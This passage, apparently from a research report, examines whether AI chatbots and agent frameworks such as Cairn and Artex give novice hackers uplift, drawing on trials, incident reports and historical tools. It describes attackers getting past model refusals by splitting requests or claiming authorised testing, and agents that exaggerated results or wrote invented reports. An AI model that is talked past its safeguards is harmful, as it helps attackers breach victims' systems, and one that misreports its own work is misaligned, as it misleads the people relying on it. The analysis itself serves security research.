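The results are probably better evidence about coding than about whole attacks. The main measure was the number of steps completed, but completing an extra step doesn't help an attacker who still fails at the last one. The researchers had also worked out what the steps were, which is part of what a novice doesn't know. An AI is more likely to refuse someone who has to ask for the whole attack at once than someone who can ask for one step at a time.

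### The largest trial

AISI commissioned a larger trial from the research organisation RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, the trial randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI. The participants were either novices or "technical" people, some of whom had a background in security. They attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that had to end in a complete attack. The AI group could use chatbots based on models such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

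AI had little measurable effect on how many people finished. On the easiest chain, completion was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If half the participants were novices, each group had about 40 of them, and a difference would have to exceed roughly 20 points to be statistically significant. An 18-point gain could therefore be real but not significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, so those results can't show which group is better either. They do show that chatbots did not enable these novices to carry out a difficult attack in the time allowed.

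Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, a mixture of basic skills and the motivation to continue. This uplift could matter more outside the laboratory, because participants in a trial have already agreed to try, while many would-be attackers presumably give up in the first hour. If AI helps them continue, it could increase the number of attackers even without making each one much more successful.

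Refusals slowed people down. Half of the AI group had at least one query refused, and a fifth of the group needed three or more follow-ups. Models had rarely refused in the tests by Che and colleagues, which fits the idea that splitting up an attack is itself a skill.

### One novice in a hacking competition

In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed one beginner for almost a year. The beginner was either Schachner or Wachter (they don't say which), and was an undergraduate who had taken one university course in security and had never tried hacking. She used Cybersecurity AI, a framework that lets a language model plan an attack and run standard hacking tools.

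After practising on beginners' puzzles, she attempted five challenges from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge, a capture-the-flag contest (CTF) in which players prove they have solved a hacking puzzle by finding a hidden piece of text. The two researchers analysed her written reflections and compared her with 29 people who had tried the same challenges and answered an online survey. The framework gave her an overview of what to try and made the early stages less mentally demanding. She explored many strategies and spent little time on each.

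A study of one person can show that something is possible, but not how common it is. Even if one novice solves every task, that result is statistically compatible with a success rate among novices anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. This novice was also unusual in having about six years of vocational experience in operating and engineering systems. The comparison group reported their own solution times, and about 69% of them had some experience using AI in security work, so they were not a control group without AI. Schachner and Wachter sensibly ran no significance tests.

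The study is more useful for what it suggests about learning. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) highlights the study's finding of "strategic passivity", meaning that the novice deferred to the AI and stopped forming her own analysis. CyLab Security Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* (2026), which uses a much larger data set, similarly reports that students who returned to the academy's hacking contest after AI tools became common improved at nearly half the rate of earlier returning students. New entrants, however, arrived better prepared than in any of the previous six years. The pattern suggests that AI may produce capable beginners who are slow to become experts, although other things also changed over those years.

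### Do novices gain more than experts?

The clearest comparison comes from reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. For *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), Basque, Doria and colleagues recruited 24 self-described novices and 24 experts in 2024 and 2025. Each person analysed two small programs and was randomly assigned AI for one of them. The researchers scored each person's understanding and divided the score by the minutes spent.

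AI raised the novices' rate from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute (a 98% increase before rounding), which brought them level with the experts. The experts gained almost nothing. The AI was best at the parts that experts could already recognise. It correctly named 85% of functions that used well-known algorithms, against 66% for people, but was no better than people at naming the others. These novices averaged two years of reverse engineering experience, so they were much more experienced than a typical script kiddie.

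| Study | AI used | Novices or all participants | More skilled participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque and colleagues | Chat and code-explaining tools, 2024–25 | Novices understood 98% more per minute | No significant change |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Chatbots, 2025 | Novices' completion of the easiest chain rose 18 points | Rose 5 points |
| Hack The Box | Agents with human oversight, November 2025 | Solve rate 3.2 times as high across all teams | 1.69 times as high in the top 5% |
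| Yu and colleagues | Agent with human direction, 2026 | Not tested | 2.7 times as many findings |

The Hack The Box figures come from an online contest between 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* treats the shrinking advantage as a sign that AI helps weaker teams most. But teams chose whether to use AI, and the top 5% of AI teams was only six teams. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, so no AI team could have solved more. Hack The Box also sells security training. Its headline figure of 3.2 is an average of the ratios for individual challenges, so challenges that few humans solved count heavily. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without.

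The last study in the table suggests that skilled people can also gain a great deal from AI. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 penetration testers, who break into networks with the owner's permission, eight hours to attack a practice network. They paired the testers by experience and randomly gave one of each pair Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model. Testers with AI made 15.3 valid findings on average, compared with 5.6 for those without it. Thirteen of the 20 testers with AI reached the internal part of the network, as did three of the 20 without it.

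The idea that AI helps novices most may hold for chatbots but not for agents. A chatbot mostly provides information, much of which experts already know, while an agent also does the work, which saves everyone time. Nobody has tested this properly, because Yu and colleagues did not include novices.

### Helping a person and replacing one

All the trials above measure a person working with AI, and the person can limit the results. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people who had an AI assistant during a 24-hour university contest. Novices often wrote vague prompts or repeated the same question, hoping for a better answer. The researchers also ran 12 combinations of agent software and Claude models on the same challenges with no human help. The best of the 12 would have finished second, at a cost of $96, though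 a novice who picked one at random would probably have done worse.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) similarly found that models working alone often did better than novices who used them.

The difference changes what counts as uplift. Let $p_0$ be a novice's chance of success with ordinary tools, $p_h$ the chance with an AI helper, and $p_a$ the chance that an agent succeeds alone. Then

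$$\text{uplift from help} = p_h - p_0, \qquad \text{uplift from replacement} = p_a - p_0$$

Suppose a novice succeeds 5% of the time alone and 15% with a chatbot, while an agent succeeds 80% of the time on its own. A trial of the chatbot would measure an uplift of 10 percentage points, but a novice who started the agent and left it alone would gain 75 points. Once agents are good enough, their unaided success rate becomes a rough minimum for a novice's success rate, provided the novice can get the agent, pay for it, point it at a target and avoid interfering.

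Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, repeated RAND's challenges with Claude Code and Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, using the AI available in April 2026. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, including the ones that had defeated nearly everyone in the trial, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

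Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out such attacks. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not give the program to novices, who might not notice, for instance, that a process had hung. One model also used progress that an earlier model had left on a target, so not every solution was independent. Neither problem comes close to explaining the change from almost no successes to complete success.

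In a follow-up to the reverse-engineering experiment, *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave the same two programs to nine models working alone. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood the programs about as well as the ten best humans. These three models took about 11 minutes per program, while those humans had averaged 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other. The solutions had already been published, so some models may have seen them in training.

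Results depended heavily on the choice of model. Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, scored zero on one program in all five attempts. The weaker models scored zero in 17 runs. In about 12 of these, the model hardly looked at the program but still wrote a full, invented report. A novice might waste days on such a report, which an expert would quickly recognize as invented.

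Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) predicts that people will pass such models around "like script kiddie hacker tools", without the safeguards that make commercial models refuse requests. Novices using them would then not face the refusals that slowed RAND's participants.

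### What agents still can't do alone

More realistic networks are harder. In the practice network Yu and colleagues built, the agent working alone made 22 findings, more than the average tester with AI, but never reached the internal systems. It kept investigating one website while most of the successful testers got in through another. This was a single run with a fairly cheap model, so a second attempt might have gone differently.

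Some of the testers' contributions took experience, such as noticing that an exploit was taking longer than it should, but a stubborn novice could have made others. For example, when the model reported that it had run out of options, one tester asked it to look more widely, and it found a way in. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much expertise still helps. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, succeeded on the first try in 19% of attacks on websites. When the researchers told it which page was vulnerable, it succeeded in 36%. For attacks that continued inside a network, a map of the network didn't help the models on average, but hints about specific flaws did. Supplying such hints takes expertise that most novices lack.

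Agents do better when the task is narrower. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Cyber scored 85.6% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known flaws. To succeed, a model has to produce a proof of concept, not a weaponised exploit. The smaller models trained for that study reproduced many flaws, but their exploits never gave them full control of a target.

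All these tests probably overstate an agent's chances in one respect, because nobody was defending the machines. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect an attack and respond. The tests can also understate what agents can do, because researchers limit how much computing the agents use, and AISI has found that raising the limit changes the measured capability. An attacker who spends more on computing could get better results than researchers measured.

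### Which results are out of date

AISI also tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete alone, measured by how long human experts would need. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since exceeded the faster trend.

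At that pace, a trial can be out of date before its results appear. None of these studies used the strongest models available in December 2026.

| Study | Models tested | What newer models have done |
|---|---|---|
| Basque and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others | Matched the best humans on the same programs, working alone |
| Che and colleagues | Mid-2025 models, including GPT-5 | No known repeat |
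| Aguirre and colleagues | Models up to August 2025 | Solved all the challenges alone |
| Sperisen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 | No known repeat |
| Doria and colleagues | GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and six others | No known repeat |
| Yu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | No known repeat |

The findings that AI gives novices little or no uplift are now the most outdated. RAND's trial remains good evidence of what novices could do with a chatbot in 2025, but it is a poor guide to what they can do with an agent now. Findings about how novices behave, such as writing vague prompts and deferring to the AI, may hold for longer, but they matter less when an agent needs only one instruction. No published trial seems to have given a group of novices a 2026 agent and asked them to attack a defended network.

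## Attacks with AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Criminals and spies have been attacking real, defended networks with AI agents since at least 2025. These attacks show what people try to do with agents, roughly how often it works and, in one case, what it cost. Unlike trials, they can't be used to measure uplift.

### From chatbots to agents

Until 2025 criminals mostly asked chatbots for text and pieces of code, then carried out the attacks themselves. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who used the company's Claude Code tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude looked for ways in, collected passwords and chose which data to steal. It also studied victims' finances to help set the ransoms, some of which exceeded $500,000.

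Anthropic argued that one person had done work that used to take a team. That person was probably not a beginner, since they had given Claude a file of standing instructions on their preferred attack methods.

The same report describes a clearer case of a novice, a seller based in Britain who was offering ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have built the harder parts of the ransomware without Claude. Earlier tools for novices were written by experts, but here a person with little skill had become a supplier. Anthropic did not say how many people bought the ransomware or whether it worked for them.

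In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign that it blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group told Claude that the work was authorised security testing and used it to attack about 30 organisations, breaking into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people intervened at four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude's output also exaggerated its results and sometimes included passwords that did not work. Anthropic had the group's logs, but it published no victims' names or technical traces, so outsiders could not check the estimate.

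In all these cases the attackers depended on a company that could read their requests and close their accounts. They could avoid this by combining free attack software with a model that nobody monitors, or with stolen access to a monitored one. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) reports that in September 2026 its researchers saw the more advanced attackers beginning to move from simple prompts to agents. That month the Israeli firm Gambit Security documented a series of agent-driven attacks that hit 25 companies and exposed at least 600,000 credit card records.

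### How Cairn works

Gambit found Cairn, a free program that coordinates several AI agents, on a server it recovered from those attacks. This prompted Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, to look for other copies. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) reports the results.

Cairn is a general problem-solver, and its developer says it was not designed for hacking. A user creates a "project" with a starting point, such as a company's website, and a goal, such as getting control of it. Agents then work in cycles, recording each discovery as a "fact" and each next step as an "intent" on a shared board. Every agent can read the whole board, so one can follow up a weakness that another has found. Hints from the user are optional.

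Users control Cairn through a web panel. Search engines that index internet-connected machines found many of these panels, some with no password. Snorre excluded empty panels, demonstrations and security firms' tests of their own clients, which left more than 20 that looked malicious. He could read the users' instructions, the agents' findings and the stolen passwords. One operator's instructions gave anyone who read them full access to the server where the stolen data went.

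Fourteen of the panels belonged to one Chinese-language operation, which had set up more than 1,100 projects. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes what seems to be the same operation to one hacker. The operation began on 25 September. By mid-October, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites, mostly online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, and had succeeded at more than 100 companies. The victims included the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins.

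A successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours, which is slow, but they worked on many sites at once. They attacked 1,200 sites in three weeks, or 57 a day. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, about 55 attacks were running at any moment. One person spending a day on each site would have needed more than three years.

### From $4 a target to $50 a breach

The agents used about $5,000 worth of AI models, according to the estimate Snorre gave Reuters. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, breaks this down into $4.17 per target and about $50 per success. The second figure is the first divided by the success rate (in dollars):

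$$\frac{5000/1200}{100/1200} \approx \frac{4.17}{0.083} \approx 50$$

Sanabria's failure rate of 90% comes from the success rate of about 8%, and he uses it to counter the idea that AI can hack anything. But a high failure rate hardly matters at these prices. Even if better defences cut the success rate to 1%, a breach would cost $417, still less than the $439 criminals paid on average for access to a company's network in early 2026.

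However, this operator's $50 often bought something worth much less than access to a network. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the agents had reached only a separate site with product support information. Deere said it had no indication that they had accessed sensitive information, and Reuters could not establish how much data the operator took. The $5,000 also leaves out servers, the operator's time and the work of turning a hacked shop into money, which exploit kit customers also had to do.

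Attackers can also shift the cost to somebody else. Amazon found groups using Artex, another agent framework, to steal the keys that give customers access to AI models. The groups then used those keys to pay for more searching. Whether such an operation can sustain itself depends on how many break-ins yield a working key. Suppose searching costs $50 per break-in and each working key provides $200 of use before its owner cancels it. If one break-in in five yields a key, $250 of searching brings in $200 of new use, and the operation shrinks. If one in three does, $150 of searching brings in $200, and the operation can grow without the criminals spending their own money.

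### Was the operator a novice?

Sanabria thinks the people running these panels have almost no technical ability, because they left the panels open and typed instructions such as "fetch credit cards", though those instructions worked.

Snorre told Reuters that the attacks were "not script kiddie stuff". At one large company, the agents found nothing wrong with the main public application, so they searched records for related systems and found a control panel. It had a subtle flaw in how it handled data, and after hours of trial and error the agents reported that they could run commands on the server. The agents did this work, so it doesn't show how skilled their user was. Specialists usually judge attackers by the quality of their attacks, which doesn't work when that quality comes from software.

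The short instructions are weak evidence too. The main operator described the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters, but an expert has no reason to write more if that is enough. Agents also solved all of RAND's challenges with simple prompts.

Skilled people also forget to change default settings, so an open panel doesn't prove that its operator is a beginner. Snorre saw no obvious state activity on the panels and assumed that government hackers would know how to secure them. Ten days later, the security company CrowdStrike described a group linked to China whose Artex controller had intermittently exposed the group's tools, target files and transcripts. In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, a report from the cloud security company Wiz, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) write that Artex shipped with its control page open to the internet by default.

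Studying only open panels also biases the sample, because it leaves out users who secured theirs. If half of all users were novices, and 60% of novices but only 20% of skilled users left their panels open, novices would make up 75% of the users a researcher could observe.

The supply of targets is the best evidence that the main operator had some skill. A typical instruction described a batch of real shops in four countries, with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million, and stated that a browser-automation program had confirmed that each shop accepted orders. Snorre concluded that the operator had automated much of the work of feeding tasks to the agents. Somebody had to decide which shops were worth attacking, collect them, test them and spread the work over 14 panels. An AI model could have written the code for this, but thinking of doing it requires an understanding of how to run a criminal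 business.

The main operator was therefore probably not a complete beginner, though nobody knows whether this person could have broken into the shops without Cairn. The people who typed "fetch credit cards" or "fetch crypto" are more likely to have been novices. There were at least three separate users, according to *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026). One of the others stole a large collection of card data, and another tried to get the agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. The main operator, who looks least like a script kiddie, still accounts for most of the known break-ins and therefore for the largest part of the harm.

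### Artex

A Chinese security engineer published Artex on GitHub in July 2026 as a free tool for authorised testing. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and its AI agents turn it into commands. Artex has no AI model of its own but can connect to most well-known ones. Investigators found that the attackers' copies they examined most often used the cheap Flash models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, partly because these did not refuse requests presented as security testing. The FBI reported these details in its *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, and said that criminals were using Artex by August.

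The developer removed Artex from GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse, but it kept spreading. Other programmers had already made hundreds of modified copies, and a commercial version called Artex Pro was available. ThreatRoundup, in *FBI* (2026), cites a count of 8,427 Artex control pages visible on the internet between June and late November, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some of these pages belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, and news of the removal may have encouraged people to try the program.

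Artex matters for novices because it attempts the steps that earlier tools left to the user. One of these is moving through a network, which the NCSC, in its 2024 forecast, did not expect AI to help novices with. The FBI says some attackers using Artex went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. McCarthy and Ramati followed one operator who tried many kinds of attack on more than a dozen organisations. At one of them, stolen passwords gave access to the company's private code. From there the attack moved into its cloud systems, copied out the secrets stored there and eventually took full control of a cluster of machines.

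An agent that can spread through a network even one time in ten gives a novice some chance of completing an attack they couldn't before. But defenders can still stop the attack. The FBI's alert also lists attempts to move to the machines that control a Windows network, and security software blocked those attempts.

Artex is also very noisy. It tries huge numbers of passwords and pages, and often labels its own accounts and files "pentest". In *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026), John Hultquist of Google says that this may make the attacks easier to detect, but that a thief may only need to grab something valuable before anyone reacts.

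### States, criminals and novices

The best-documented users of these frameworks work, or seem to work, for governments. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group linked to China that targeted more than 200 organisations. Over 11 days in October, one of its controllers attacked targets in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications providers and American defence and semiconductor organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026).

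Accounts of how well the campaign worked differ widely. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that at nine organisations, CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in, which would be under 5% of the targets. The headline of Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) says the group compromised 140, or up to 70%. The larger number may include every target where an exploit worked, even if nobody could establish what happened next. Nine is the safer figure for serious intrusions, though it is a minimum.

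*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft blamed another Chinese state-backed group for using Artex against ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers. According to the FBI's alert, the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. But in the version that the Kansas news site Hays Post published six days later, *FBI warning* (2026), the attack "resulted in attempted sign-ins" to those systems. Attempted sign-ins may fail, so it would be wrong to count 2,250 victims.

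Spies seem to use Cairn too. Palo Alto Networks found Chinese-speaking hackers using it for 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. The target sectors in Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) look more like a government's interests than a thief's. Google reported that hackers used Cairn in an intrusion into the American aerospace sector.

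An unidentified attacker used Artex to steal data from South Korean financial institutions, according to CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The FBI considers the motive financial and says the thieves took personal information on about 67,000 people. Amazon attributes the theft of AI keys to several groups with links to China. It also describes a campaign that used live deepfake video to try to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, which would be unusual for a beginner.

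| Campaign | Tool | Reported scale | Probable user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministries, defence and telecoms | Artex | Over 200 targets, at least nine serious intrusions | State-backed group |
| ConnectWise's customers | Artex | Access to, or attempts on, 2,250 systems | State-backed group |
| Semiconductors, defence and civil society | Cairn | 25 operations, at least 19 organisations | Probably spies |
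| Theft of AI keys | Artex | Large, but no count | Organised criminals |
| South Korean finance | Artex | Data on 67,000 people | Criminal of unknown skill |
| Online shops | Cairn | Over 1,200 tried, over 100 breached | Criminal with some skill |
| "Fetch credit cards" and similar | Cairn | No count | Possibly novices |

Novices appear only in the last row, and only as a possibility, partly because security companies do the reporting. These companies have more reason to investigate and publicise an attack on a foreign ministry than one on a small shop. They can also often recognise a state-backed group from its earlier work, which a newcomer doesn't have.

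Officials and vendors nevertheless describe Artex as a tool for beginners. The FBI says it lets people "with minimal technical expertise" carry out complex operations. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian says "even my grandmother can use it", and Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike says attackers now need only the intent. The tests by Sperisen and colleagues support these claims about what the software makes possible, but neither the FBI's alert nor the ABC story identifies a beginner who has carried out such an operation with it. The original Artex has a Chinese interface, which may have kept some novices away until other developers published translations.

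Early users of Metasploit were also hard to identify as novices, and the fastest of them were apparently organised. Spies and experienced criminals may have been the first to notice the new frameworks and know how to use them.

### What the official counts can show

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks and said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

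Meyers agrees that agents have not invented new kinds of flaw. But exploit kits attacked known flaws in widely used programs, usually with a patch available, whereas Cairn and Artex often find familiar kinds of mistake in software that a company wrote for itself, such as a page that doesn't check who is requesting it. Nobody has published these individual flaws, and no vendor will send a patch. Such companies used to be fairly safe because few criminals had time to look. Sanabria recalls that the criminals who broke into Uber in 2016 had collected more than 100,000 working logins but had used only two by the time they were arrested.

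Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is an increase from fewer than seven a day to about 52. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the total also includes those that did not. News about AI attacks may also have led companies to check their systems and report older break-ins, and a single breach at a supplier can produce reports from many of its customers.

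Even if AI caused the entire rise, the number of attackers might be very small. At the spring rate, Japan would have had at most about 105 reports in 16 days, so October had roughly 725 extra. The main Cairn operator breached about 100 companies in three weeks, a rate of about 76 in 16 days. Ten such operators, all attacking Japanese companies, could explain the increase, but so could several hundred novices who each broke into two or three companies. The total number of reports can't distinguish between these two cases.

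Counts of control pages are also a poor measure of how many people use the tools. In early November researchers could see more than 1,600 Artex pages on the internet. That would mean about 115 users if each ran 14 pages, like the main Cairn operator, or 1,600 users, including legitimate testers, if each ran one. Pages behind a firewall would add an unknown number to either figure. The total of 8,427 is larger mainly because it covers almost six months, so a user who changed servers could be counted more than once.

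Wiz, which sells protection against these attacks, linked nine incidents to AI agents at the end of October and counted 20 more over the next three weeks. Requests to its incident-response team tripled. Other companies report the same, and Hultquist says that some response firms are turning victims away. These reports are good evidence that attacks increased, since companies don't usually pay for emergency help without a reason. They are weaker evidence of how many attacks involved AI, because investigators who have just learned to recognise an agent's traces will find those traces more often.

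On 5 December, the FBI's second notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), widened the warning from Artex to agent frameworks in general. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. The notice gave no count of incidents. ThreatRoundup notes that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

Some incidents that autumn had no known link to AI agents. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence connecting Artex with the outages that hit Microsoft, several banks and American air travel in November. In the same week, somebody put cryptocurrency-stealing malware on about 178 major websites in less than a day by tampering with a service the sites all used. There is no sign so far that AI was involved, but the attack reached more sites than the main Cairn operator had breached in three weeks.

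Of the four factors of harm, the number of attempts per attacker has clearly risen. The chance of success was about 8% in the one campaign with usable figures, and nobody knows what it would have been without AI. The loss per success ranged from very little, at SharkNinja, to the theft of thousands of people's data. The number of attackers matters most for the argument about novices, but there is the least evidence about it.

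### What ordinary criminals do with AI

Forum posts are a better guide to ordinary criminals than reports on famous intrusions. In 2023 the security company Sophos found that many forum members were sceptical of AI, and two of the forums it examined had fewer than 100 posts on the subject. Hughes and colleagues studied a much larger sample, which ran to the end of 2025, and found that unskilled members still got more use out of ready-made scripts than out of AI.

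This may be a reason to expect that novices will use agents. A chatbot in 2025 gave a beginner code that the beginner still had to correct, install and use. Cairn and Artex are ready-made tools of the sort these forum members already preferred. The members may therefore have been right about chatbots, but their posts may have been little help in predicting what happened once somebody packaged the agents. Nobody seems to have published a similar study of the forums since Artex appeared.

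Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* sorted criminals who use AI by whether they used it to write malicious software, run larger criminal campaigns or look for vulnerabilities. Their skill varied widely within each category, and some of the malicious code was very sophisticated. An expert and a beginner can use the same model for the same purpose and get quite different results.

A few beginners have been caught, and nearly all of them had used chatbots. In 2024 a Tokyo court gave a suspended prison sentence to a 25-year-old man with no background in computing who had used several chatbots to write ransomware. He had hidden his purpose by asking for the parts separately, but he is not known to have attacked anyone with the program. In February 2025 Japanese police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 on suspicion of using stolen passwords to open mobile phone accounts, which they resold.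 The boys had reportedly used ChatGPT to improve the program that tried the passwords.

The boys did more harm than the man, although his program was potentially much more destructive. They already had the passwords and a way of making money, so they could immediately benefit from a small improvement to their software. The man had no victim, no way into a network and apparently no plan for getting into one.

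In December 2025 Japanese police arrested a 17-year-old over an attack on a chain of internet cafés that exposed data on about seven million customers. He too had reportedly used ChatGPT, but he was not a novice. Press reports said he had taught himself to program as a child. The suspected leader of the KillSec ransomware gang may also have been young but not a novice.

No court appears to have convicted a beginner of an attack with Cairn or Artex. The first known attacks with either date from August 2026, and cybercrime cases usually take a year or more to reach a verdict. Users who left their panels open will probably be among the first in court, because anyone who found the panels could read their instructions to the agents.

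## What the cases share and what they predict for AI-assisted novices

The table below compares the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 with ten earlier cases. The last column rates the evidence on who attacked and how much harm they did.

| Case | What it automated | Who entered | Attack volume | Damage | What ended or limited it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATAN, 1995 | Finding known flaws | Over 10,000 downloads, skill unknown | No clear change | No clear change | Little to steal | Weak |
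| Metasploit, from 2003 | Running known exploits | Fast, probably organised groups; novices uncounted | Bursts within a day of new exploits | Unknown | Patching | Fair on speed, weak on novices |
| Cobalt Strike, from 2012 | Keeping control after a break-in | Ransomware gangs, state-backed groups | Unknown | Some very costly attacks | Court orders and seizures | Weak |
| Public exploit code | Writing the exploit | Unknown | Probably up | Unknown | Patching | Large samples, but only correlations |
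| Exploit kits, 2006–2016 | Breaking in through browsers | Hundreds of operators | Up a great deal | Small per machine, total unknown | Arrests, then better browsers | Good on operators, poor on losses |
| Booters | The whole attack | Thousands of mostly young customers | Up a great deal | Usually minutes offline | Warnings, and takedowns for a few weeks | Good |
| Mirai's code, 2016 | Building a botnet | Up to 33 operators | No earlier count | One very large outage | Supply of insecure devices | Fair |
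| Ransomware services | Malware, negotiation site, unlocking | Up to 194 affiliates at LockBit | Up | Very large | Skill inside networks, refusals to pay | Good for LockBit |
| Leaked ransomware code, 2021–22 | Malware only | Small gangs, perhaps a large one | Probably up slightly | Unknown | Skill inside networks | Weak |
| EternalBlue, 2017 | Spreading between machines | Two government-backed groups, some criminals | Two worldwide outbreaks | About $14 billion | Patching | Strong for WannaCry |
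| AI agents, from 2025 | Most of an intrusion | States, experienced criminals, possibly novices | Up | Unclear | Too early to say | Weak on novices |

### Four patterns and their exceptions

This history suggests four patterns. Skilled groups adopt a tool before novices do, the number of attacks rises more than the loss from each one, a few tools or suppliers account for most attacks, and making money from attacks becomes the hard part. The next table shows whether each pattern holds in the ten earlier cases.

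| Case | Skilled groups first | Volume up more than loss per attack | A few tools or suppliers dominate | Making money is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATAN | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Metasploit | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Cobalt Strike | Yes | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear |
| Public exploit code | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Exploit kits | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
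| Booters | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mirai's code | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Ransomware services | Probably | No | Yes, until 2026 | Yes |
| Leaked ransomware code | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| EternalBlue | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |

Nearly half of the 40 entries are "Unclear", mostly because nobody recorded who the attackers were or what their victims lost, so the patterns are rough guides at best.

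Skilled groups were the first to use Metasploit, Cobalt Strike and EternalBlue, all of which left difficult work to the user. But novices used booters from the start, because booters did the whole job for customers who only wanted to knock somebody offline. Novices seem to adopt a tool when it does the whole job they want done, however advanced it is. Artex and Cairn still leave the user to choose victims and turn stolen data into money, so novices may not adopt them in large numbers until somebody sells those steps too. The skilled groups' head start may also be smaller than it looks, because investigators recognise a known group more easily than a newcomer.

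The pattern of more attacks with small losses fits exploit kits and booters, but not Cobalt Strike, ransomware and EternalBlue, which all helped attackers after the break-in. An attacker who can spread through a company and lock its files causes a much bigger loss than one who infects a home computer. AI agents attempt both the break-in and what follows, so there is no good reason to expect only the number of attacks to rise.

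A few suppliers dominated whenever anyone could measure the market, as Angler did among exploit kits and ten sites did among booters. The ransomware market became less concentrated during 2026. Martin reports that the NCSC considers Artex the predominant agent framework but names five others. Police could once exploit concentration by arresting the leading supplier. When the software is free, concentration mainly helps defenders recognise attacks, since thousands of attackers who use Artex leave similar traces.

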